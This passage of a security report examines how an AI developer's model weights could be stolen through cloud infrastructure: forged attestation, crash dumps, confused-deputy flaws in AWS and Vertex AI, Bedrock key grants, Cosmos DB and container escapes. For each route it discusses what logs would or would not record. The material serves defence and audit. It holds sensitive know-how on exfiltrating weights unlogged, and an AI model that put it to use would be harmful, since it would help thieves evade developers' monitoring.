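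A forged attestation report is worse for a developer than a missing one. A careful developer might release the key to its weights only to machines that pass attestation. If a forged report passed that check, the developer would send the key to the thief, and its records would show a normal delivery to an approved server.

Intel (2025) replied that its security assumptions already excluded physical attacks of this kind, and TEE.fail didn't change that. According to the forum post, AMD took the same view and planned no firmware updates, and Intel can't fix the encryption with a software update to the processor. Both companies had published this limit before the attacks, but customers who bought the feature to protect themselves from the building's owner could easily have missed it.

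Nvidia's rack-wide protection extends encryption to more links but doesn't repair those processors. Support for encrypting the PCIe link directly, and for authenticating devices on it, began to arrive in the Linux kernel in February 2026. This support should leave less data exposed to software mistakes, but it doesn't change how the processor encrypts its own memory.

Security specialists still rate confidential computing highly. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing for AI fourth in importance among security priorities. A tamper-proof hardware module for model weights, which developers can't yet buy off the shelf, came eighth. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since some contributors work for a company that sells AI security services, though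 its business is testing and auditing, not chips.

Until such hardware exists, protection against physical attack depends on controlling who enters the building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites with restricted physical access, fixed software and limited outside connections. RAND says operators could build them now with proven technology, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because the restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. In an ordinary commercial data centre, the best evidence of a physical attack would probably be door records, camera footage and maintenance tickets. The provider or its landlord holds these, so the developer would have to know when to ask for them.

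## Crash dumps and debugging data

When a program crashes, the computer can save a copy of the program's memory, called a crash dump, for engineers to study. If the program serves a model, the dump could include weights and the credentials used to fetch them. Someone could steal the dump without opening the weight file or logging in to the server, so logs of those two actions wouldn't show the theft.

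### From the crash to the debugging system

When a processor hits an error it can't recover from, the operating system ends the program and can write the program's memory to a file, called a core dump. *CUDA Core Dump* (You, 2025) describes this sequence for users of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. A dump of the operating system's kernel can contain data that the kernel was handling for many programs.

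The next step is scrubbing, which removes secrets from the dump. *Knowledge & Learning-based Adaptable System for Sensitive Information Identification and Handling* (2021) describes a method in which programmers put secrets in a special area of memory, and the system wipes that area before it writes the dump. Engineers can still follow what the program was doing.

Wiping a memory area removes only what a programmer remembered to put there. *Keep your memory dump shut* (2024) examined memory dumps of password managers, which are designed to protect secrets, and found that many contained passwords in plain text, often repeated many times. Searching a finished dump for secrets is also unreliable, because the search can miss passwords stored in a disguised form.

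A person or an automatic program then copies the dump to a debugging system. Operators deliberately allow few users and few tools on production networks, which run the live service. Engineers investigating a crash need source code, debugging software and colleagues to consult, which are usually on an ordinary office network. The dump therefore moves from a network where almost nobody can read it to one where many people can.

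Deletion should be the last step in handling a crash dump. Microsoft says in a guide to its Azure regions that it can keep support data for up to 90 days. Deleting the central copy doesn't remove any copies that engineers have made on their own machines.

### Dumps the developer makes

The developer is responsible for crash dumps inside the virtual machines it rents, as Microsoft's *Azure guidance for secure isolation* confirms for Azure. An ordinary dump copies main memory, which weights pass through while the server loads them.

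An accelerator dump copies the memory that holds the weights. NVIDIA's software can write one when a program on the chip tries to access memory it isn't allowed to use. Engineers have to switch the feature on, and by default it then saves everything in the chip's memory. You considers a full dump impractical for a large model because the file would run to hundreds of gigabytes. Other settings leave out the memory and still show which routine failed. When the vLLM team had trouble with GLM-4.5V, an openly available model, they used an accelerator dump to find the faulty routine and could fix the problem without studying the weights.

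Using accelerator dumps in production is also discouraged because they slow the chip down. A server that is answering customers should therefore have no such files on it, and a monitoring agent could raise an alert whenever one appears. The developer should also watch the dump settings, because one of them allows a dump on request, without a crash. NVIDIA's *6.35. Coredump Attributes Control API* lists this setting as off by default.

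A dump written to the server's own disk, like any other copy made from memory, leaves no entry in the developer's storage or key logs. Many serving programs run in containers, temporary packages that disappear when the program ends, so You recommends saving dumps to permanent storage. If the dumps go to a different bucket from the weights, and the developer logs reads only of the weight bucket, nobody will have a record of who opened them.

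### Dumps the provider makes

The provider takes dumps of its own hosts, and the developer has no say in when this happens. *Kernel Dump based Online Repair*, by Microsoft employee vaybhav_shaw (2025), describes how Azure does it. When Azure's repair software detects a fault, it takes a snapshot of the host's kernel while the machine is still running. Another program on the host uploads the snapshot to an analysis service, which identifies the fault, such as a virtual network switch that has stopped responding, and records it in a table. The repair software uses that record to decide what to do.

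The process is automatic and available in every Azure region. Microsoft wants to cut the time it takes to decide to move a customer to another host from as much as 26 minutes to three. That is a good reason to take dumps, and Microsoft probably takes a lot of them. vaybhav_shaw doesn't mention whether Microsoft scrubs the dumps, how long it keeps them, or whether customers receive any record. A kernel dump normally leaves out most of the memory of the virtual machines on the host, but it could contain fragments of data moving to or from them.

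Microsoft asks for consent in other cases. Owners of Azure Sphere devices, small connected computers, must opt in before Microsoft collects crash dumps from them, according to Microsoft's *Configure crash dumps*. If a customer's virtual machine on Azure crashes, the dump stays on that machine, and Microsoft says its engineers need the customer's explicit permission to examine it. Customer Lockbox and a system of temporary permissions then log what the engineers do.

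In a support article, however, Microsoft says that Azure engineers can take a memory dump of an Azure machine. The two statements are compatible if the engineers always ask first, but Lockbox has exceptions for emergencies. Microsoft's *Confidential VM FAQ* says that a host memory dump cannot be generated from inside a confidential virtual machine.

If nobody can read a customer's memory on AWS's Nitro servers, as AWS claims, then AWS can't take dumps that contain it. Google's position is less clear. An engineer who opened a dump containing a customer's content should leave an Access Transparency entry, but automatic collection of the dump might not leave one, because Google's standard automated systems are exempt.

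### The stolen Microsoft signing key

In the best-known case of a secret said to have escaped in a crash dump, nobody has found the dump. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators link to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the case in detail. The board was a panel of US officials and private experts who reviewed major security incidents.

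The hackers had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's login system uses to mark login tokens as genuine. A login token is a short piece of data that shows a user has already logged in, and the key let the hackers make their own. Microsoft created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked in 2023. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's business email service also accepted tokens signed with it.

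The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the theft, because it had paid for a premium log of access to its mailboxes and written its own alert rule for that log. The Commerce Department hadn't paid for the log. When it asked for older entries, Microsoft couldn't provide them because it had never collected them.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had finished investigating how the hackers got the key. According to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and produced a crash dump. Scrubbing should have removed the key, but a race condition (a fault that depends on the timing of two operations) left it in, and Microsoft's checks missed it.

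Microsoft then moved the dump from its isolated production network, where it doesn't allow email or web browsing, to a debugging system on its internet-connected corporate network. Its scan for stray credentials missed the key there too. Later, the hackers took over the account of an engineer who had access to the debugging system. Microsoft called this the most probable way they got the key, but said its log retention policies had left it without logs showing specific evidence of the theft.

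On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The race condition affected whether a dump could leave the signing system, not whether the key was in it. Microsoft also withdrew its suggestion that moving such a dump was standard practice, saying that its rules at the time had not prohibited it, though they do now. Its leading hypothesis was still that operational mistakes had let the key out and the hackers had reached it in a debugging system through the engineer's account.

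The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It found that Microsoft had no evidence or logs showing that a crash dump had contained the key or that the key had left in one. Microsoft told the board in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publishing its September explanation that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the public version four months later, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

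Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses for how the hackers got the key, including that an insider stole it during its creation and that a quantum computer broke the encryption. It was still investigating them when the board finished its review. The hackers broke into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the account of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought, and looked for documents about identity systems. But Microsoft has no direct evidence that this break-in led to the theft of the key.

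The crash dump is therefore one of several plausible explanations, although Microsoft first presented it as the result of a completed investigation. The case is stronger evidence of the risk of losing logs while the secrets they help protect still work. The key worked for seven years, but by 2023 Microsoft no longer had the 2021 logs that might have shown who took it. Without them, nobody can say whether the dump was stolen, or whether it ever contained the key.

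### Okta's support files and the Linux flaws

Diagnostic files can expose secrets even when nothing has crashed. Okta sells login services to other companies, and its support staff routinely ask customers for recordings of their browser traffic to diagnose faults. Okta (2023) acknowledged after a break-in that these recordings can contain login tokens. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an intruder had access to support files from 134 customers and used tokens in those files to take over the sessions of five.

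In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), traced the access to an account belonging to the support system itself. An employee had saved the account's password in a personal Google account, which an intruder had probably compromised.

Okta's logs had recorded the downloads, but its investigators missed them for 14 days. Opening a file from a support case produced a different type of log entry from opening it in the separate "Files" tab, and Okta searched only for the first type until a customer, BeyondTrust, gave it a suspicious network address. Okta then found that the logs it had received were missing the intruder's last few hours, and a new search turned up more stolen files. Someone looking for a stolen dump could make the same mistake by searching for reads of one folder when the thief had opened the file another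 way.

A developer that attached a dump to a support request would be in a similar position to Okta's customers. The file would be in the cloud provider's or chip maker's support system, and that company would hold the logs.

In May 2025 the security company Qualys (2025) disclosed flaws in two Linux crash handlers, the programs that collect dumps. They were Apport, which Ubuntu uses, and systemd-coredump, the default on Fedora and on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10. Normally only the machine's administrator can read systemd-coredump's files. The flaws let someone with an ordinary account on the machine read dumps of certain programs that run with extra privileges. Qualys demonstrated this by obtaining users' hashed (scrambled) passwords.

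Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, said this demonstration had limited real-world impact, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Flaws* (2025). That seems fair for model weights, since serving software doesn't normally run as one of these privileged programs. But the flaw in Apport, a tool for studying crashes, affected every Ubuntu release since 16.04, which came out in 2016. Debian, another version of Linux, wasn't vulnerable by default because it doesn't install a crash handler unless the user adds one.

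### Part of a model, or the key to all of it

A full dump of one server may contain only part of a large model. If a two-terabyte model ran on servers with eight H100 chips each, a thief would need dumps from at least four of them to get all of it. But software faults often affect every server running the same code, and You notes that when one accelerator's program exits, others that were using its memory can report errors too. If engineers had switched on full dumps everywhere, a single incident could put most or all of a model in a debugging system.

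With an egress limit of ten megabits per second, a dump that large would take about 18 days to transfer, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about 26 millionths of a second. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights, but that copy might be less well guarded because its owner believed the encryption protected it.

The risk from a leaked credential depends on how long it works. A server that reads weights from S3 normally uses temporary credentials, which expire within hours, so a thief who found them in last week's dump couldn't use them. A thief who used them before they expired would leave an entry in the developer's storage log for each read, if the developer had turned on logging for file reads.

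A permanent password exposed in a crash dump works until someone changes it. The most dangerous case is a developer that encrypts its weights itself and decrypts them inside its virtual machine, because the decryption key is then in the server's memory and could end up in a dump. Anyone with that key and a copy of the encrypted file could decrypt the weights on their own computer, and the key log would not record it.

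### Who can apply the defences

| Defence | Dumps in virtual machines the developer rents | Dumps of the hosts beneath them | Dumps in a provider-run model service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch dumps off, or leave accelerator memory out | Developer | Provider | Provider |
| Wipe secrets before writing the file | Developer | Provider | Provider, and perhaps the developer in software it supplies |
| Encrypt the file | Developer | Provider | Provider |
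| Delete the file quickly | Developer, or the provider if it has a copy for support | Provider | Provider |
| Log who opens it | Developer, or the provider if it has a copy for support | Provider | Provider |

At a site dedicated to one developer, the division of responsibility depends on who administers the hosts. A developer that runs its own hosts has to apply every defence. If the provider runs them, the first two columns apply, and the developer can only request the host protections through its contract.

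Leaving accelerator memory out of crash dumps hinders the developer least, because engineers can usually find the faulty routine without it. For harder faults, You recommends reproducing the problem in a small example. The example could use random numbers in place of the real weights, which would then never have to leave the server. Switching off dumps is safer but can leave engineers unable to find the cause of a crash. Qualys suggests disabling dumps of privileged programs as a temporary fix for the Linux flaws, and warns that administrators then can't analyse those programs when they crash.

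Encryption is most useful if the crashed server can't decrypt its own dump. The server could encrypt the file with a public key, while a separate service held the private key needed to decrypt it. To read the dump, an engineer would have to send a request to that service, which would log it. The encryption would also protect the dump if someone copied it to an office network, until an engineer decrypted it.

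A developer should delete a crash dump as soon as engineers have fixed the fault, but keep the log of who opened it for at least as long as any secret in the dump remains useful. That might be a day for a temporary credential, while for weights it is as long as a theft would harm the developer. Replacing keys on schedule shortens the time they remain useful. Microsoft stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, and had no automatic alert to warn staff that keys were old.

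## Cloud services that act with the customer's permissions

A developer's storage log can contain reads made by the cloud provider's services rather than by the developer's own employees or programs. A backup service reads files to copy them, a training service reads data and saves checkpoints, and a model service loads weights to answer requests. These services run on the provider's machines, outside the developer's account, and start with no right to open the developer's files. They therefore need a service identity, which is an account that a cloud service uses to act on a customer's resources.

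Giving the service an employee's credentials instead would be worse, because a service identity can have its own short list of permissions, and the developer can withdraw that identity without locking anybody out. But anyone who can direct the service, or take over its identity, can use permissions they don't have themselves.

### Who creates a service identity

On AWS, a service identity is usually a "role", a set of permissions that a trusted party can take on for a limited time without a password. One part of the role lists what it may do, such as reading a particular bucket, and the other, the trust rule, lists who may use it. The developer can write both parts or let the service write them. For example, AppSync, an AWS service that connects apps to databases, has an option to create its own role, according to Datadog Security Labs' *A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (2022).

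Google creates and manages many of its service identities. It calls these accounts "service agents", though they have nothing to do with AI agents. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026), a study for the security company XM Cyber, reports that Google often automatically gives these accounts broad permissions across a whole project. A project is Google's basic unit of ownership, like an account on AWS.

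On Vertex AI (now Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform), the default service agent for customers' AI agents could read every file in the project's storage buckets. The one for customers' training code could also write and delete files there. Google presumably chose broad defaults because it can't know in advance which bucket a customer will use, and a service without the right permission fails. With such defaults, any service that a small experiment uses can reach model weights stored in the same project.

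### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its permissions for them. Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Engineers had given Tymshare's compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Customers could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output.

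One customer gave the compiler the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same system directory. The operating system checked that the compiler could write there and let it overwrite the billing records, which the customer had no right to touch. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters", and nothing in its request separated the customer's rights from its own.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct, and became unsafe only when Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy rejected the obvious fix of having the compiler refuse certain file names, because other sensitive files existed and some customers had good reasons to write to that directory. Tymshare did let the compiler choose which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use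 it. A customer without a token for the billing file could not have made the compiler write to it.

Cloud services recreate the compiler's position on a larger scale, because one service holds permissions from thousands of customers. In simplified form, an AWS trust rule might be:

*Allow the AppSync service to use this role.*

The rule identifies the service but not the customer it must be acting for. Every AppSync customer can give AppSync instructions, so the rule is safe only if AppSync itself refuses to use one customer's role for another. AWS lets customers add a condition that closes this hole:

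*Allow the AppSync service to use this role, if the request comes from account 111122223333.*

AWS calls the account condition aws:SourceAccount. A narrower condition, aws:SourceArn, limits the role to one resource, such as a single backup vault or training job. With either condition, AWS's permission system does its own check, so a mistake in the service's check no longer exposes the role. Both conditions still rely on the service to report correctly which account it is working for.

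### AppSync in 2022

Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring company, found a flaw in how AppSync checked requests to use a role. AppSync normally rejected a request to use a role from another customer's account, but it missed requests that capitalized one field name differently. An attacker who knew the full identifier of a role that trusted AppSync, in any AWS account, could make AppSync use that role and reach any resource open to it.

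The researchers reported the flaw on 1 September 2022. AWS reproduced it the next day and had fixed it by 6 September, and both companies made it public on 21 November. A developer's weights would have been exposed only if the developer had given an AppSync role access to them, which would be odd. The same mistake in a backup or training service would be more serious, because those services often need to read weights.

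AWS (2022) said it had analysed logs going back to AppSync's launch and had "conclusively determined" that the only such activity was between accounts owned by the researcher. Datadog searched the logs it held for its own customers and found no sign of an attack. Nobody outside AWS appears to have checked AWS's wider analysis, but the statement shows that AWS had kept the relevant records for the whole life of the service. A customer relying on the default 90-day history could not have searched that far back.

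### Google's hidden build account

*ConfusedFunction*, published by the security company Tenable on 24 July 2024, describes a problem inside a single customer's project. Cloud Functions is a Google service that runs small programs on request. When a customer creates or updates a function, Google starts a build service in the background to prepare the code, and it used to give that service a default account with broad permissions. Someone with permission only to edit functions could put code into the build and take over that account, gaining access to services such as Cloud Storage.

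The attacker would first need some access to the customer's project, so this flaw would be useful to a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen low-level login. It matters for weights because a developer might restrict its weight bucket but let junior staff edit functions, without knowing that the build account could give them a way into the bucket.

In mid-June 2024 Google let customers choose a different account for these builds. It also changed the default for newer projects, but left older build accounts unchanged so that existing software would keep working. Tenable says the new arrangement still requires fairly broad permissions, and that customers are responsible for securing these accounts because the accounts are in the customer's project. That is the usual division of duties, but it is hard for customers to secure an account that Google creates in the background. Tenable (2025)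 later found that Google Cloud Composer, which schedules data-processing jobs, exposed the same build account in a similar way.

### Vertex AI

The published cases closest to theft of model weights involve Vertex AI. In November 2024, Ofir Balassiano and Ofir Shaty of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published details of two flaws in it, according to The Hacker News (2024).

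Unit 42's *ModeLeak* explains that training jobs ran under the service agent for custom code, so someone with permission only to start a training job could reach all of the project's storage buckets and database tables.

The other flaw exposed models directly. The researchers deployed a model with hidden code in their own test project, and the identity that ran it could copy every other model deployed from the project. It could also copy adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google had disabled the export button for these tuned models, but their files were still readable. An adapter works only with the base model it was made for, and Unit 42 doesn't report reaching the weights of Google's own base models. A company serving its own complete model would have risked having all of that model's weights copied.

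Google fixed both flaws, but in January 2026 Shparaga and Hasson found another way to exploit the service agent for custom code. An account with a read-only "Viewer" role could get full control of a machine in a cluster running Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. The account could then use the service agent to read and write storage buckets, although limits on the agent's token blocked some more dangerous actions. Google told them the service was "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team.

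Shparaga and Hasson also reported a route through the service agent for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Unit 42 examined the same service agent in research that OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) dates to 31 March. According to Unit 42's *Double Agents*, an AI agent containing malicious code could obtain the service agent's credentials and read all the project's storage. The credentials also gave access to private Google repositories containing the software behind the service. Google confirmed that other controls prevent the service agent from altering Google's production software.

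This time Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts the service uses, and recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own. The default permissions may be convenient for a company testing a chatbot, but a company that stores weights in the same project has to discover and override them.

Two more flaws came from the way Google's software chose storage buckets. Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so if software picks a predictable name, a stranger can create that bucket first and receive files meant for someone else. On 20 February 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed such a flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for tracking training runs. Google listed "model theft" among the possible results and said customers didn't need to act.

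Thirteen days later, Unit 42 told Google about the same weakness in the software library that customers use to upload models, according to *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026). The library checked that a bucket existed but not who owned it, so Google's service agent loaded the model from a stranger's bucket as if it belonged to the customer. This is another case of the problem Hardy described. In tests, an attacker had about 2.5 seconds to replace the model with one containing malicious code, though there was no such time limit for copying the uploaded model. The malicious code could then read the customer's other deployed models, including a complete one with its trained weights.

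Google added random characters to the bucket name on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. Because the library runs on customers' own machines, developers are protected only after they install version 1.148.0 or later.

| Case | What an attacker could reach | Fix | Provider's public statement on past use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AppSync, 2022 | Resources open to AppSync roles in any customer's account | AWS repaired the check | Logs since launch show only the researcher's accounts |
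| Cloud Functions, 2024 | Other services in the same project | Narrower accounts for new builds; old ones unchanged | None in Tenable's account |
| Vertex AI training and models, 2024 | The project's storage, tuned models and adapters | Google fixed both flaws | None in Unit 42's account |
| Vertex AI Ray clusters, January 2026 | The project's storage | None at publication | None in XM Cyber's account |
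| Vertex AI Experiments, February 2026 | Another customer's models | Google patched the service | None in Google's bulletin |
| Vertex AI agents, March 2026 | All files in the project's storage | New documentation and advice to use custom identities | None in Unit 42's account |
| Vertex AI model uploads, June 2026 | Uploaded models and the customer's other deployed models | Two updates to the library | None in Unit 42's account |

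GCVE's public vulnerability record for the February flaw (2026) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none", meaning CISA knew of no attacks or public attack code. The rating isn't evidence that Google searched its logs, as AWS said it had for AppSync.

### What the customer's log shows

When Datadog's researchers used AppSync, an AWS service, to act through a role in a second test account, that account's CloudTrail log recorded AppSync as the caller. The fields that normally give the caller's network address and software also contained only AppSync's name. Nothing in that part of the entry identified the customer who had instructed AppSync.

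AWS must have had more information, because it could tell that both accounts in every suspicious case belonged to the researcher. The victim of a real attack would have had to ask AWS for that information. If the role had regularly listed the contents of a bucket, a thief's request to list them would have looked normal.

Google's logs would also show a read by a service agent and a read by someone who had stolen its credentials under the same account name. The entries usually include the caller's network address, which could expose a thief working from an outside computer, but only if the customer has switched on logging of file reads.

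Some of the copying in the Vertex AI cases would probably have left no entry in the customer's log. Vertex AI keeps deployed models in a "tenant project", which Google owns and dedicates to one customer, so reads of the buckets there would appear in Google's logs. A model uploaded to a stranger's bucket is even harder to trace, because the storage log for that bucket belongs to the stranger.

### Key grants in Bedrock

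On Amazon Bedrock, the encryption key affects which access records a customer can see. Customers can fine-tune some models or import their own, and Bedrock stores the resulting weights in a bucket that AWS controls. AWS's *Encryption of custom models* says that Bedrock encrypts these weights by default with keys that AWS owns. Customers can't view those keys or audit their use, so only AWS has the decryption records.

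The customer can instead choose a key that it manages itself. Bedrock then needs a grant, a permission to use a particular key for particular operations. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model:

1. An employee starts the job under one of the company's roles. Bedrock asks the key service for a primary grant, which lasts until someone deletes the model.
2. Bedrock uses the primary grant to create secondary grants for individual tasks, such as training the model or copying it. These end automatically when the task does.
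3. Under a grant, Bedrock asks the key service for a data key, a separate key that encrypts the model file. Bedrock keeps an encrypted copy of the data key.
4. When Bedrock needs the model again, it asks the key service to decrypt the data key, and then uses that to decrypt the weights.

The company can see Bedrock's requests to the key service in its own CloudTrail log. AWS's sample entry for a primary grant shows the company's role, the user's session name and, in the "invokedBy" field, Bedrock's name. This is better than the AppSync entry because it connects the service's action to someone in the company. The network address field still contains only Bedrock's name.

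| Event | Owner of the model and key | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock receives a grant | Entry with the role that started the job | Can have a record |
| Bedrock decrypts the data key | Entry for use of the key | Can have a record |
| Bedrock reads the encrypted model file | No entry, because AWS owns the bucket | Entry if AWS logs reads there |
| A program reuses a data key it already has | No entry | No entry in the key service |
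| A program copies weights from a server's memory | No entry | Perhaps no entry |

Once a program has the decrypted data key, it can decrypt the model file any number of times without contacting the key service. One entry in the key log could therefore cover one legitimate load of the model, or a load and a theft. The log also contains decryptions unrelated to loading weights. For example, Bedrock stores a small piece of encrypted text beside each custom model and decrypts it to check that a user has permission to use the key.

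Imported models produce more log entries. AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models* says that secondary grants for these models also cover on-demand inference, in which Bedrock answers requests as they arrive. The customer's key adds a second layer of encryption over AWS's own, so reading the file requires decrypting both layers.

The owner can revoke a grant or change the key's policy at any time, and Bedrock then can't decrypt the model again. That would help after a suspected theft but wouldn't affect weights that someone had already decrypted. AWS describes these grants for customers' custom models, not for the models that Anthropic or OpenAI supply to Bedrock.

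### Limiting and watching the services

A developer can limit the damage from a confused service by giving it few permissions. A backup role, for example, might only be able to read one bucket and write to another. Google's advice to replace default service agents with custom accounts has the same purpose. Keeping the weights in a separate account or project also helps, because a service enabled for an experiment elsewhere then gets no automatic access to them.

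Permission to run code under a service identity deserves the same care as permission to read the weights. In the Vertex AI cases, someone with permission to deploy a model, or even just to view a cluster, could reach the project's files. Unit 42 recommends letting very few people deploy models in projects that contain sensitive ones, and keeping test systems separate from live ones.

Every AWS trust rule that names a service should have source conditions, including the rules for roles that a service created automatically. These conditions stop requests from other customers' accounts but not from inside the developer's own account, because the account number matches. A thief with an employee's login could still tell the service to copy the weights, so the developer also needs to limit who can instruct it.

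A developer that encrypts the file with its own key can require a second permission to read it. A service that has access to the bucket but not to the key can't read the file. AWS also recommends a condition called kms:ViaService, which lets a role use the key only through a chosen service such as Bedrock. Someone who stole the role's credentials then couldn't use the key directly, though they might still be able to use it through Bedrock.

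Datadog suggests two warning signs in the logs. One is a burst of denied requests under a service's name, which may come from a thief trying many actions without knowing what the role allows. The other is a service doing something for the first time, such as listing buckets when it has only ever read one database. Alerts on first-time actions should produce few false alarms on a weight bucket, because only a handful of services have a reason to read it.

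A developer can also compare each service's reads with the commands that caused them. If a backup service reads the weights, the developer's log should contain the command or schedule that started the backup. In an attack like the one on AppSync, the attacker gives the command from another account, so the developer would find the read but no matching command. If the command came from inside the developer's account, the matching entry would show which login gave it.

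## Flaws that let one customer reach another's data

A cloud company rents the same data centres, and often the same physical servers, to thousands of customers. Each customer, or tenant, should be able to reach only its own data. The provider builds and maintains the barriers between tenants. If a barrier fails, an attacker with an ordinary account may be able to reach a developer's data without stealing a password. The AppSync flaw of 2022 was one example. The developer's logs may not record the intrusion, because the attacker works inside systems that only the provider can monitor.

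### Three barriers between tenants

Shared services, such as databases and login services, separate customers in software. They run the same programs for everyone, and those programs have to check which customer each request comes from. A mistake in the check, or an internal key that opens every account, removes the separation.

Other barriers are on the server. A virtual machine has its own operating system and runs on a hypervisor, while containers on the same host share one operating system kernel. Containers start faster and waste less memory, but a flaw in the kernel or in the tools that set containers up can let a program escape onto the host.

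The last barrier between customers is the processor. Two virtual machines on one server may share caches, the small, fast memories where a processor keeps recently used data. Some processors have flaws that let one program work out what another has left there.

A developer that rents a server with eight accelerators usually gets the whole machine, so no other customer is on it to break out of a container or study the cache. But the developer's logins, storage and encryption keys are in services shared with every other customer, and a flaw in one of those services could expose the weights to an attacker anywhere in the world.

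### Cosmos DB in 2021 and 2026

In August 2021, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a flaw in Cosmos DB, a database service that Microsoft runs on Azure. They named it ChaosDB. Cosmos DB lets customers run code in a "notebook" next to their data. From the notebook's container, the researchers obtained internal keys for managing the service, according to Wiz's *ChaosDB explained*, and could then get unrestricted access to the databases of several thousand customers.

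The most valuable thing an attacker could take was a customer's primary key, a long-lasting password for reading and writing everything in the account. Wiz's *ChaosDB* explains that from February 2021 every new account had the notebook switched on by default. Microsoft switched it off after three days if the customer hadn't used it, but a key stolen in those three days kept working. Fixing the flaw didn't invalidate leaked keys, and Microsoft apparently couldn't change customers' keys itself, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft Azure flaw exposed 'thousands' of customer databases*, so each customer had to do it.

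Microsoft (2021) said its investigation indicated that neither the researchers nor anyone else had used the Cosmos DB flaw to access customer data. It notified the customers whose keys the researchers' work might have exposed. Wiz thought the flaw had probably affected most of the service's customers, because it had existed for months, but said it didn't know whether criminals or spies had used it. Microsoft also told customers who had enabled diagnostic logs to check them. Customers without those logs couldn't check, and those with them would have had to tell a thief's requests from those of their own programs, which used the same key.

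On 30 July 2026 Wiz disclosed a second way into every Cosmos DB database. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* describes a flaw in the software that handles one of the service's query languages. The software turned customers' queries into code and ran it with restrictions. The researchers bypassed the restrictions and could then run their own programs on the gateway, a group of machines that handles queries for many customers.

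The gateway needed a customer's primary key to run that customer's queries, and it could get the key of any account. It used a single signing key that worked across all tenants and regions. Anyone holding the signing key could also search a directory of accounts by organisation to find a particular company's databases. Private databases were exposed too, because the gateway enforced their network restrictions. Customers therefore had no setting that would have protected them, according to the blog onyxdigital.

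Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the researchers' route within two days. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft did not remove the signing key until July 2026, when it finished introducing a new credential system in all regions. For about eight months, anyone who found another way onto the gateway could perhaps have used the same key. Microsoft said it had tested extensively for similar routes and found none.

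Nobody is likely to keep terabytes of model weights in Cosmos DB. The danger to weights is indirect, because Microsoft's own services, including its login service Entra ID, store data there. Wiz says these databases were potentially accessible but doesn't claim to have opened them. It advises cloud companies to isolate each tenant's code tightly and keep powerful credentials outside that boundary. A storage or model service that used one key for all its tenants would have the same weakness, and a thief could exploit it to reach the weights directly.

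### The NVIDIA container toolkit

Many cloud companies install the NVIDIA Container Toolkit on the host so that containers can use graphics processors. Part of the toolkit runs with high privileges while a container is starting. In 2025 Wiz found that a malicious container could exploit this to take full control of the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* attributes the flaw to a subtle misconfiguration in hooks, the small programs that run during startup.

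The flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2025). In its notice, NVIDIA listed data tampering and information disclosure among the possible results. Wiz demonstrated the attack at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin and won $30,000 (SecurityWeek, *Critical Nvidia Toolkit Flaw Exposes AI Cloud Services to Hacking*).

How much a customer could reach depended on how the cloud company arranged its servers. If containers from several customers shared a host, an attacker who took over the host could read the other customers' files and memory, including any weights. If the company ran each customer's containers inside a separate virtual machine, the attacker would only have taken over a machine they were already renting. The list of products doesn't show which arrangement a provider uses, so a developer has to ask.

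Wiz had found related weaknesses in 2024 at Hugging Face and Replicate, two AI hosting companies that run models their customers upload. Some model formats can contain program code as well as weights, so a company that loads a customer's model may also run that customer's code. Wiz's researchers uploaded models containing their own code and found that they could have reached other customers' data. Both companies fixed the problems.

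The evidence of a container escape is in the host's logs, which the provider holds and an attacker who controls the host could alter. No single company can search every server for past attacks. NVIDIA supplies the toolkit but doesn't run most of the servers that use it, so each cloud company would have to examine its own.

### L1TF Reloaded

Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor throws the result away, but traces of the data can stay in the cache. An attacker's program can sometimes deduce the data by timing its own reads of memory. L1TF, discovered in January 2018, is one of the oldest flaws of this kind, and cloud companies introduced defences against it long ago.

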